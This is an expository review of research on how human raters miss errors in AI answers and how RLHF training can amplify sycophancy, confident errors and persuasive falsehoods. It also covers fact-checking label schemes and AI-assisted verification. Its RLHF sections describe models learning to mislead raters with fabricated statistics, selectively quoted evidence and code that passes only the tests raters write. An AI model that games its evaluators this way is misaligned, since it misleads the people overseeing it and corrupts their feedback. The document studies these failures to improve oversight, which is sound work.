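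The length effect almost disappeared in *SocialArena* (2026), where annotators followed detailed criteria and had to justify every choice. The longer answer won only 51% of comparisons. The researchers credit their criteria, the required justifications and the task, which was role-play with short answers. No second group judged the same answers freely, so we can't tell how much the instructions contributed.

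### Why raters miss errors

Raters may miss an error because they didn't check the answer, or because checking wouldn't have revealed it. They may also notice or suspect the error but care more about something else. Most of these experiments can't fully separate these explanations, but some results fit one better than the others.

The best evidence that raters didn't check comes from the second experiment by Hosking and colleagues. Raters could find inconsistencies just by comparing the answer with the request on the screen, without expertise or searching. They reported inconsistencies in 2.6% of assertive answers, while the researchers found them in 19.3%. For cautious answers, the figures were 8.5% and 14.6%.

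Raters may miss errors partly because they are saving effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators who reviewed an AI's labels showed a weak tendency to report fewer errors, which reduced their own work. Bonuses for the best performers made little difference. *compar:IA* (2026), the paper on the French voting site, also acknowledges that some voters may not read both answers carefully.

Ordinary people can often do better when they check claims. According to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on misinformation, crowd workers who searched for evidence and justified their verdicts in writing often agreed with expert fact-checkers. Those who wrote better justifications also tended to be more accurate. However, they judged individual statements, while a chatbot's answer may contain a dozen claims.

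The programmers are the clearest case of people who checked and still failed. They had the right tools and used them, so telling them to check would have helped little. More time might have helped, since they had only four minutes to read two answers and test the code. A missing step is even harder to catch, because readers can't look it up unless they already know it should be there.

The first group of overall scorers in the study by Hosking and colleagues rated how happy they would be with the answer if they had sent the request themselves. They were not told to put accuracy first. Somebody who wants a product description might reasonably be happier with one that has a small mistake than with a refusal.

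People may even prefer an answer whose accuracy they doubt. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants could find a response more satisfying than a refusal even when they thought it less accurate than genuine information. The researchers suggest that people value getting a definite answer. A clear instruction to put accuracy first would probably work best on raters like these, because they already doubt the answer.

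## Training a model against raters with little time to check

In the experiments on confident wording, raters judged existing answers. RLHF uses such judgments to train a model to produce answers raters are likely to approve, so errors they tend to miss can become more common. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF.

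### Two tasks and three rewards

For the first task, the researchers used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The model chose between two answers and wrote a short argument for its choice. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. For the second task, the model wrote Python programs for problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average.

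Both models were small, with about seven billion parameters. The team trained the question-answering model twice, each time with a different reward model. One reward model predicted whether people would accept a particular answer and argument, and the other was trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

The researchers didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train a third reward model, so they ran a pilot study of how people check code. Participants wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two raters and 0.49 between raters' verdicts and true correctness.

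The 35 raters for the questions were native English speakers hired through the freelance site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten students with Python experience rated the programs. After a trial round, the team dropped candidates who agreed blindly with the model, tested carelessly or seemed to be using ChatGPT.

Raters had three minutes per question, with the passage on the screen. A typical passage was about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which takes most people around 15 minutes to read. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests, but the interface stopped them from copying it into a chatbot. Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers earned from $1 for a fully confident wrong verdict to $9 for a fully confident correct one. These payments gave raters a stronger incentive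 to be right than a flat hourly wage would.

### What changed after training

The models' accuracy barely changed, but raters approved more of their answers and made more mistakes.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
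| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

The last column covers only items the model got wrong both before and after training. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters were wrong about these items more than half the time.

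We can estimate from these figures how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers. A mistaken verdict either accepts a wrong answer or rejects a correct one. If accuracy stayed exactly the same, then as a share of all answers,

rise in wrong answers accepted = (rise in approval + rise in mistaken verdicts) / 2

For programs, this gives (14.3 + 14.4) / 2 = 14.35 points, so nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. For questions with the task-specific reward, it gives 10.8 points. That is more than the 6-point rise in approval, so raters must also have accepted fewer correct answers.

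The raters put in as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes per question both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Nine of the ten programmers made more mistakes judging those programs, though with so few people the result only just reached statistical significance.

### What persuaded the raters

One question concerned the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. The original model gave a vague argument for the wrong option, that publishers would have more money. The trained model chose the same option but supported it with quotations full of figures, including a claim that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the UK economy. The rater agreed with the answer, writing that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

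Wen and colleagues describe this evidence as fabricated. Even if it were genuine, a gain to the national economy wouldn't show that publishers would have more money. A rater could have noticed that without reading the passage.

The original model also invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and their logical errors were harder to spot. The trained model also quoted real sentences selectively, which could mislead even raters who compared the argument with the passage.

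The trained model's wrong programs could pass every test a rater wrote, while the original model's usually failed the first one. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original's, yet only the trained model's program passed everything the rater tried. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more complicated loops and fewer helper functions, so raters had to rely more on their tests. The model need not have intended to deceive anyone, because a program that handled two simple cases and failed the rest earned the full reward.

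### Why training finds the errors that raters miss

Raters who catch nine out of ten errors in a model's answers can catch a much smaller share after the model is trained on their ratings, even if they check just as carefully. Training discourages the errors they catch and leaves or encourages the ones they miss.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a mathematical account of this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. In the ideal case, a model that balances reward against staying close to the original model writes answer y to prompt x with probability

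π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y))

where π₀ is the original model's probability, r is the reward and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. With one wrong answer and one right answer, training multiplies the odds of the wrong one by e^(β × reward gap).

In the earlier example of a confident error that won 60% of comparisons, the reward gap was about 0.41, so each unit of β multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 1.5. If the model originally gave that answer 10% of the time, it would give it 14% of the time at β = 1, 46% at β = 5 and 87% at β = 10, so a fairly mild preference among raters could make an occasional error the usual answer. If raters had preferred the right answer by 60 to 40, training at β = 10 would have cut the error rate from 10% to about 0.2%.

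Real rewards are more complicated than in this example. Shapira and colleagues show that under strong optimization, a few wrong answers with exceptionally high rewards can outweigh a higher average reward for correct ones. The shift is also small if the original model almost never gives the wrong answer. In their experiments, agreeing with the user and correcting the user often earned different rewards, and these differences changed the models' behaviour in every setup they tested.

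Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of predicted approval. Accuracy improved, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than with the flawed rewards. On the passage questions, only the choice of answer earned a reward, so the arguments were generally unconvincing, and raters often said they were unsure. The persuasion therefore seems to have come mainly from rewarding approval rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

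### Was the experiment realistic?

The most serious objection concerns the training setup. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens during training. They had GPT-4o compare the shortened and full passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models didn't receive the passages. In a rerun of the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

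The critics then gave both the model and the Chatbot Arena reward model the full story. They also switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model that could read the whole text, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, it learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

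The original team replied that shortened inputs are common in training software. They said they had withheld the passages from the reward model on purpose, because a person with limited time can't check a long article.

The second reply has some merit. A reward model without the passage is much like a rater facing an uncheckable claim, since both must rely on how convincing the argument sounds. But the model being trained also lacked most of the passage, and raters' limited time doesn't justify that. The question-answering results are good evidence of what can happen when a model can rarely find the right answer and can earn more reward by being persuasive, but much weaker evidence about a model that is given the facts.

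Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know how often raters would have accepted the improved model's remaining errors. A model can be right more often and still be more convincing when it is wrong. They also didn't retrain the programming model. About a third of its problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. But it had the full description for most problems, so the programming result is harder to dismiss, although its reward came from two tests rather than from people.

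The time limits were tight but not unusually so, since some of Bard's raters also had three minutes, often with no passage to consult. But careful readers can answer these questions when they have enough time, as the people who supplied QuALITY's correct answers did. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or compare raters of different ability, so we can't tell how much it would have helped to give raters more time or use more capable ones.

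It is also unclear how the results apply to larger models. A more capable model can earn rewards honestly more often, as the rise to 72% suggests, but its errors may also be harder to spot.

Commercial training has produced at least one similar failure, an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. In an example Lambert gives, a user reported feeling like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful". However, Chandna and colleagues point out that the known cases in deployed systems came from training on feedback from users, not hired raters. Users may enjoy being agreed with, while a rater reading someone else's conversation has less reason to. These cases therefore show that optimizing for approval can go wrong, but not that it does so with paid raters.

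### Persuasive falsehoods and difficult misconceptions

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested how often people and a reward model prefer a persuasive false answer to a correct one. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability that Anthropic's Claude 2 assigned to each being true. One of the easiest was that the Sun burns fuel in a chemical reaction, and one of the hardest was that Georgia produces the most peaches of any US state (California does).

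For each misconception, a model wrote one paragraph agreeing with it persuasively and another explaining why it was wrong. The reward model used to train Claude 2 usually preferred the correct explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the false answer 45% of the time. When the correct answer was a bare denial, such as "I don't think that's right", the reward model preferred the false answer 95% of the time across all misconceptions. Training a model against this reward model would strongly encourage it to explain its answers, whether or not they were right.

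Five crowd workers then compared the false paragraph with the correct explanation for each misconception, making 1,330 comparisons in all. They tended to choose the correct one, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The instructions told them not to check facts elsewhere, so they could not check any claim beyond their own knowledge.

Finally, the researchers instructed a model to deceive, generated 4,096 answers from it to each misconception, and had the reward model pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers still endorsed the falsehood. An ideal judge that picked a truthful answer whenever there was one would have reduced this to about 25%. Across all the misconceptions, selection with the reward model made the answers more truthful, but far less than it could have.

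This was a harsher test than ordinary rating work, because the false paragraphs came from a model trying to mislead people. The researchers also concede that some of the misconceptions they used may be true. But they found a related pattern in 15,000 ordinary comparisons from Anthropic's dataset, where raters were more likely to prefer a response if it was truthful, and also if it matched the user's beliefs. Raters who reward both don't give a clear signal when the user is wrong.

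Reinforcement learning increased some forms of sycophancy in Claude 2. But the model was already sycophantic before that stage, so raters' preferences were probably not the only cause.

### Confidence in newer models

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their fine-tuned versions on 22,267 short factual questions. Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points in every pair. Wrong answers that the model gave a probability of at least 95% became 10 to 35 times as common.

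Confident correct answers became more common too. For Qwen3-8B, they rose from 1,885 to 5,140, while confident errors rose from 50 to 1,768, so the share of its confident answers that were wrong rose from 2.6% to 25.6%. Confidence here means the probability that a model assigns to its own words, not an assertive tone. Users don't normally see this probability, but developers can use it to decide which answers to withhold or send to a person for checking.

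The fine-tuned models had learned from written examples as well as preferences, so the comparison doesn't show how much raters contributed. Huang and colleagues also followed one family of Llama models through the stages of training. Learning from examples narrowed the range of answers the model was likely to give, and preference training then widened the top answer's lead over the others, even when that answer was wrong. In another model, they limited how far this lead could grow, and confident errors fell by up to 35.3% compared with standard preference training.

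*Forward versus Backward* (2026) reports that preference training made a model more accurate but less likely to notice its own mistakes. When checking its work, the original model flagged 67.8% of its errors, while two trained versions flagged 44.7% and 46.3% of theirs. Part of this drop may have occurred because training removed the easy errors and left those that are harder to notice.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that preference training has also reduced some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. These are among the easier falsehoods for raters to recognise.

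### No credit for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on automatic tests. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used an AI grader that scored answers on a ten-point scale and might still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a made-up fact.

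The errors begin before this scoring has any effect. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will make some errors even if its training text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to withhold such guesses, but it would then score lower on most benchmarks. Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises its average score when the search finds nothing.

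They propose telling the model how confident it needs to be. If the threshold is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. Vempala (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the same work, recommends a similar scheme with negative marks for errors.

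The scheme depends on the grader knowing the correct answer. A rater who overlooks an error would give it 1 point instead of taking away 9. If raters spot errors with probability d, the expected score for guessing becomes

p + (1 − p)(1 − 10d)

When raters catch one error in five (d = 0.2), a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of 2p − 1, so a model gains by guessing whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, even though the stated threshold is 90%. When raters catch one error in ten or fewer, any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Penalties for errors can therefore do little to discourage guessing on subjects where raters can't check the answers.

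### Rewards that check facts

For mathematics and some other subjects, software can check answers without a rater. This avoids the problem of models persuading raters, but training on those checks can still make a model overconfident. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards and found the most overconfidence when a model earned points only for correctness. Such a reward gives a correct answer the same score whether it is hesitant or confident.

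Researchers can instead have the model state its confidence and penalize the squared error. If it claims confidence c and is right with probability p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

which is lowest when c equals p. A model that is right 60% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.24 if it claims 60% confidence and 0.33 if it claims 90%. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) also trains a model with a rule under which honest confidence scores best. It cites earlier evidence that standard reward models favour answers with high stated confidence.

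Models may rarely express doubt before this kind of training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that fewer than 5% of responses initially stated a confidence below 50%. The training improved average calibration, but the models still used a few high confidence values for both right and wrong answers. Reinforcement learning makes some of a model's existing responses more likely, so it had few low-confidence responses to reinforce.

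Long answers are harder to check automatically. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that rewarding factuality alone can have unintended results. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) explains that one such result is very short answers, so the reward also has to cover detail and relevance. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a simpler reward of 1 or 0, based on comparing the whole answer with retrieved documents. This is meant to discourage any answer containing incorrect information while preserving correct answers and admissions of ignorance.

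Automatic checking takes time too. According to *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, one common method can take several minutes per answer, though software can check many answers in parallel.

Automatic checking also shares a drawback with WebGPT's procedure. A reward based on the number of supported claims penalizes true facts that no document records. Penalizing only contradictions instead would let through invented facts that no document contradicts.

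## Fact-checking tasks: a "cannot tell" label and help with checking

Anyone rewarding accuracy has to decide how to treat claims that the evidence doesn't settle. Researchers who build fact-checking datasets faced this problem before chatbots were common, and many gave raters a third label besides true and false. Their raters also judge one claim at a time, so a rater who is unsure about a date can say so without judging the rest of the answer.

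### Splitting an answer into claims

The wrong answer in the cardiology example might split into three claims: verapamil slows the heart, doctors use it for atrial fibrillation, and a user with Wolff–Parkinson–White syndrome can take it. A rater with a search engine would soon find support for the first two. The third is dangerous, but the rater can see this only if the claim still mentions the syndrome.

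Methods differ in how much context they keep. *FActScore* (2023), a test of AI-written biographies, splits the text into "atomic facts" that each contain one piece of information. According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the test, a language model made the first split, and annotators corrected and completed the list before checking it. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) object in *VERISCORE* that this kind of splitting leaves pronouns unexplained, so a claim may begin with "His notable film credits" without naming the actor. Their method, VeriScore, uses a few neighbouring sentences and, for answers to questions, the question too, which gives it a better chance of keeping the syndrome in the claim.

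VeriScore also extracts only claims about an event or a state, with the times, places and other details a reader needs to identify it. It ignores opinions, fiction and advice. An earlier method, SAFE, turned one sentence about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims, the first of which was that the museum is a place. Splitting a sentence this way counts one fact several times and raises the score with trivial claims. Annotators preferred VeriScore's lists to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgments.

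Leaving out advice has a cost, though. If the chatbot had written "You should take verapamil", that sentence might never have reached a rater.

### Three sets of labels

*FEVER* (Thorne et al., 2018) contains 185,445 claims that people wrote by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Other annotators then labelled each claim Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo and, for the first two labels, recorded the sentences that justified their choice.

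*A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) explains that NotEnoughInfo means Wikipedia doesn't settle the claim, even if another source would. The label can also mean that the annotator didn't find the evidence. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) says that annotators checked claims against the opening sections of articles, and that there was a trade-off between working fast and finding all the evidence.

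| | FEVER | FActScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | Altered Wikipedia sentences | Everything in a biography | Only events and states |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Up to ten Google results |
| If the evidence contradicts the claim | Refuted | Not-supported | Contradicted |
| If the evidence doesn't settle it | NotEnoughInfo | Not-supported | Inconclusive |
| Claims left out | None by label | Irrelevant ones | Advice, opinions and fiction |

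FActScore's Irrelevant label covers off-topic claims and claims that depend on an unsupported one. If a biography mentions a film that doesn't exist and then describes a prize it won, the claim about the prize doesn't count as a second error.

In VeriScore, annotators checked 320 claims and found 42% inconclusive, 55% supported and 3% contradicted. Some of the inconclusive claims were too vague, such as one about a "systematic review" that didn't say which review. For others, the search results didn't mention part of the claim. Annotators saw titles and short excerpts, so the full pages might have settled more claims.

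Song and colleagues then merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category, because only nine of these 144 claims were contradicted. The answers score 55% if inconclusive claims count as failures and 95% if they are left out.

*TRUE* (2022), which compares automatic tests of consistency, did much the same with FEVER, treating supported claims as consistent and all others as inconsistent. This suits a closed-domain task, but in an open-domain one it groups true but obscure claims with false ones.

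### Instructions for different kinds of doubt

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* presents JSFactCheckBench, a set of 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Its guidelines separate several reasons why a rater might be unable to judge a claim:

- *NotEnoughInfo* is for a factual claim that the supplied web pages don't settle. One example gives the exact minute of Ohtani's birth.
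- *Unevaluable* is for a sentence that no evidence could settle, such as a value judgment, a hypothetical, or a statement that the government spends "a large budget" on something. If the sentence gives a figure for the budget, the rater has to check it.
- *Unclear* is for a claim that makes no sense, perhaps because the software split the answer badly.

Another rule covers claims that something hasn't happened. The example is that Japan's weather agency has not announced that extreme heat will begin in April 2024. If none of the pages mentions such an announcement, the rater marks the claim Supported and adds a comment. This lets raters accept negative claims, which GopherCite could rarely prove with a quotation. The rule is sensible for a weather agency, whose announcements are public. But raters would also have to mark as Supported a claim that a small charity has never had a complaint,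 even if the pages don't cover complaints.

Raters marked 49% of the claims Supported, 13% Refuted, 29% NotEnoughInfo and 9% Unevaluable. The NotEnoughInfo share was also 29% among claims that directly answered the user's question.

Nearly every claim came with pages to read, about nine on average, so raters seldom chose NotEnoughInfo because they had no pages at all. But they couldn't use pages behind a paywall or follow links to other pages, and the researchers had removed PDFs from the search results because reading long documents would have cost too much. Official statistics and reports are often published as PDFs, so some of the claims labelled NotEnoughInfo would probably have been easy to settle with other documents.

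### When one rater finds evidence and two do not

Three people judged each claim in JSFactCheckBench. A Supported or Refuted label overrides any NotEnoughInfo labels, because the rater who chose it had evidence. If raters split between Supported and Refuted, the majority decides. Unevaluable and Unclear count only if all three raters agree on them.

Suppose the claim is that the village lifeboat station closed in 1923. One rater finds a sentence on the eighth page that confirms the year and marks the claim Supported. The other two miss the sentence and mark NotEnoughInfo. The override rule makes the final label Supported, while a majority vote would make it NotEnoughInfo.

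Here the override rule is clearly better. The first rater has to record the link and the passage, so anyone can check the decision. NVIDIA's method, which keeps the scores that agree best, would tend to discard the score of a lone rater like this one.

But the same three labels could come from a mistake, for example if the first rater misread a sentence about the next village's station. Suppose the pages contain decisive support for half of all claims and settle nothing about the rest. Each rater finds the support, where it exists, with probability f. Where it doesn't, each rater wrongly sees support with probability e. If raters work independently, the chance that a single Supported label among three is right is

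f(1 − f)² / ( f(1 − f)² + e(1 − e)² )

With e at 5%, this is 73% if raters find the evidence half the time, but 17% if they find it nine times in ten, because two raters that thorough are unlikely to both miss a sentence that is really there.

The override rule therefore suits evidence that is easy to miss. If raters find it half the time, the rule correctly labels 87.5% of the supported claims, compared with 50% under majority vote. But it also wrongly labels about 14% of the unsettled claims as Supported, compared with less than 1% under majority vote. JSFactCheckBench's raters spent about three minutes per claim on up to ten pages, so they could quite plausibly have missed evidence.

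To check the labels, two more annotators relabelled 50 claims, and all the label sets agreed on 94% of them. These annotators were given the passage used in the original judgment, so the agreement is stronger evidence that raters understood the passages they found than that they found every relevant passage. When only one rater finds a passage, showing it to the other two before settling the label would catch many of the misreadings with little extra work.

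### Asking raters to flag their doubts

A rater can also choose a label and still be unsure of it. In *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), four hired raters and one of the researchers checked 560 claims from AI answers about the news. The hired raters had nine or ten articles for each claim and could choose from five labels, including one for insufficient evidence and one for conflicting evidence.

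The instructions stress that a lack of evidence doesn't refute a claim. They also forbid raters to use outside knowledge, even of a fact as familiar as the capital of the United States. If two articles conflict, raters may not side with the more trustworthy one, which is almost the opposite of what Google tells its search raters to do.

Raters entered TRUE in a separate column if they were unsure of their label for any reason. The instructions said, "You will NOT be penalized for indicating uncertainty", and explained that the flags would help identify tricky claims. Raters who fear losing work if they release too many tasks have no such assurance.

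Agreement between raters, corrected for chance, was 0.68 for the 56% of claims that nobody flagged and 0.38 for the flagged claims. Some disagreements were mistakes and others were reasonable differences in interpretation, so the flags identify claims that need another look but don't show which rater was wrong.

Metropolitansky and Larson didn't use the flags to decide the final labels. They took the majority label for 81% of claims and the researcher's label for the rest, and merged the "insufficient evidence" and "refutation" labels. But a developer could easily use such a column, or the confidence ratings that NVIDIA collected, for other purposes, such as sending doubtful claims to a specialist.

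A flag doesn't help when a rater is confident in a wrong verdict. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which people who had help with checking were also confident in their wrong verdicts, with average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Search results or an AI explanation

Si and colleagues compared different kinds of help by having 80 crowd workers each judge 20 claims as true or false, with no time limit. The claims came from a set of 200, half of them true, that people had written to fool fact-checkers. One group saw only the claims. Three others also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, a ChatGPT explanation based on those paragraphs, or both. A fifth group saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

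| Help | All claims | ChatGPT's explanation right | ChatGPT's explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Both | – | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | – | 73% | 56% |

The last two columns divide the claims by whether the single explanation gave the right verdict, including for groups that didn't see it.

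People took 2.5 minutes per claim with the paragraphs and one minute with the explanation. At these rates, the explanation group produced about 44 correct verdicts an hour and the paragraph group about 17, so a company that pays by the hour would be tempted to supply explanations.

When ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than chance. ChatGPT's own verdicts were right 78% of the time, slightly more often than those of the people reading its explanations, so a company that hires people to catch the AI's mistakes could get similar accuracy without them. Some participants said they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the subject, and raters who cannot check a claim are in the same position.

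Showing people arguments on both sides reduced this over-reliance, but people were then less accurate when the original explanation was right. ChatGPT could also argue well for a false claim. One such claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. He ranked fifth, but ChatGPT's argument for the claim simply repeated the wrong rank.

Participants could answer only true or false, with no "cannot tell" option. One false claim was that the Bee Gees had toured eleven times. A participant found only a couple of tours in the articles but still judged the claim true, even though the explanation on the screen correctly said that the evidence didn't support it. The participant's notes describe a case of insufficient evidence, which neither answer covered.

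### Which help leads to over-reliance

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, used ordinary sentences from Gemini's answers instead of trick claims. Its AI checker searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Over 1,918 sentences, the checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters working alone.

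The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of usable runs that agreed as the checker's confidence. For the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the checker was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using people for these sentences and the checker for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, higher than either alone.

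Ten groups then rated the harder sentences with different parts of the checker's output on the screen. These were some of the results for the 280 sentences:

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Checker right | Checker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

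The last figure is an estimate from the other results in its row and the checker's 60.5% accuracy. Only search results with quotations significantly improved overall accuracy. Raters given the reasoning and verdicts did best when the checker was right but much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

The gain from quotations may be smaller than it appears in the table, because a caption in the paper gives the unaided figure as 69.3%. Search results without selected quotations made little difference (68.7%). A simple form of debate, in which raters saw two opposing outputs, did no better (64.9%), though the WebGPT and GopherCite papers had suggested debate as a remedy.

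Raters relied too much on the checker despite warnings in the tutorial that it made mistakes and on the screen that its information could be misleading. A bonus worth an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy didn't stop this either. Hiding the verdict seems more effective than telling raters not to trust it.

Quotations also stopped helping as raters gained experience. In a later round, people from the same pool were 74.1% accurate on these sentences without help, and quotations didn't significantly improve their accuracy. Showing them everything, including the checker's confidence, reduced it to 70.0%.

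The study had a label for doubt, "Can't confidently assess", but asked raters to avoid it and scored it as incorrect. This is a fair way to measure how often raters reach the correct verdict, but using the same rule to collect training data would encourage guessing, as most AI benchmarks do.

### A larger test in 2026

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of AI assistance with 416 raters on 3,957 questions about facts, reasoning, bias and AI misbehaviour. In one, Anthropic's Sonnet model offered up to three possible answers with short reasons, in random order and without confidence levels. In the other, Google's Gemini broke the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

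Three raters judged each question, and their most common answer counted. Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the suggested answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with its suggestions. The equivalent fall for Gemini was from 36.2% to 21.8%.

The suggested answers lowered accuracy most on FACTS, a factual test, where it fell by 26.3 percentage points. The assistants couldn't search the web, so their suggestions came from memory. This help resembled the kind that DeepMind's raters handled badly, because it gave answers and reasons without quoted evidence. On two of the other tests, when the model's first choice was wrong and another suggestion was right, raters who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time on one test and 16% on the other.

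Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't prove the assistance caused these changes. They also had less success than DeepMind in combining human and AI answers. On 12.7% of all questions, unassisted raters were right and Sonnet was wrong, so choosing perfectly between the two would have scored 78.0%, compared with Sonnet's 65.3%. The methods Shi and colleagues tried were, on average, slightly worse than using the better source alone. DeepMind's approach relied on a confidence score that tracked accuracy fairly well for one kind of task, and it may not transfer to others.

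### What it costs to check every claim

JSFactCheckBench cost $14,632 and took 294 hours of annotation. Three raters together spent about nine minutes on each claim, at a cost of $7.50. An average answer contained eleven claims, so checking one answer cost about $86 and took an hour and three quarters of labour. By comparison, WebGPT's raters finished two whole answers in ten minutes.

Developers can reduce this cost by using one rater per claim, or by having people check only the claims on which the AI checker is unsure, which were 15% of the sentences in the DeepMind study. With the second option, though, nobody would review the checker's confident mistakes.

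The tests of AI models on JSFactCheckBench left out the 175 Unevaluable claims, so some parts of an answer still have no score. This is right for a test of factual accuracy, but a user may care most about those parts, such as a recommendation. Someone would still have to judge them in the ordinary way.

### Turning "cannot tell" into a reward

Training needs a number for each answer, so a developer who collects a "cannot tell" label must decide what it is worth. If S claims are supported, R refuted and N unsettled, and an unsettled claim earns v points, one simple score is

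(S + vN) / (S + R + N)

JSFactCheckBench has 929 supported, 250 refuted and 559 unsettled claims. The score is 53% if each unsettled claim counts as zero (v = 0) and 70% if each counts as one half (v = 0.5). Leaving out the unsettled claims gives 79%.

A fair value for v would be the share of unsettled claims that are true. A developer could estimate this by having specialists check a random sample. If 70 out of 100 turned out to be true, v would be 0.7. But training with that value would reward every unsettled claim equally, including invented ones. The model could then learn to invent more claims, the true share would fall, and the developer would need a new sample.

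Setting v to 0 avoids this but makes the reward depend heavily on the evidence source. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* rechecked claims in AI-written biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty percentage points for models that wrote long answers. Among claims on which two human auditors agreed, the automatic checker was correct on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A model trained on such a reward would often lose points for claims that the evidence supported.

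The reward for declining to answer is also hard to set. One method in the study, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Leaving aside the other parts of its reward, a model with probability p of being right should attempt an answer only if

2p − (1 − p) > 1

which means p must be above two thirds. On a set of difficult short questions, the untrained model in the study's main comparison was right about only 18% of those it attempted, so declining would nearly always pay. Some of the researchers' KnowRL runs did collapse into refusals, though a run with a different learning rate and a preparatory training stage did not.

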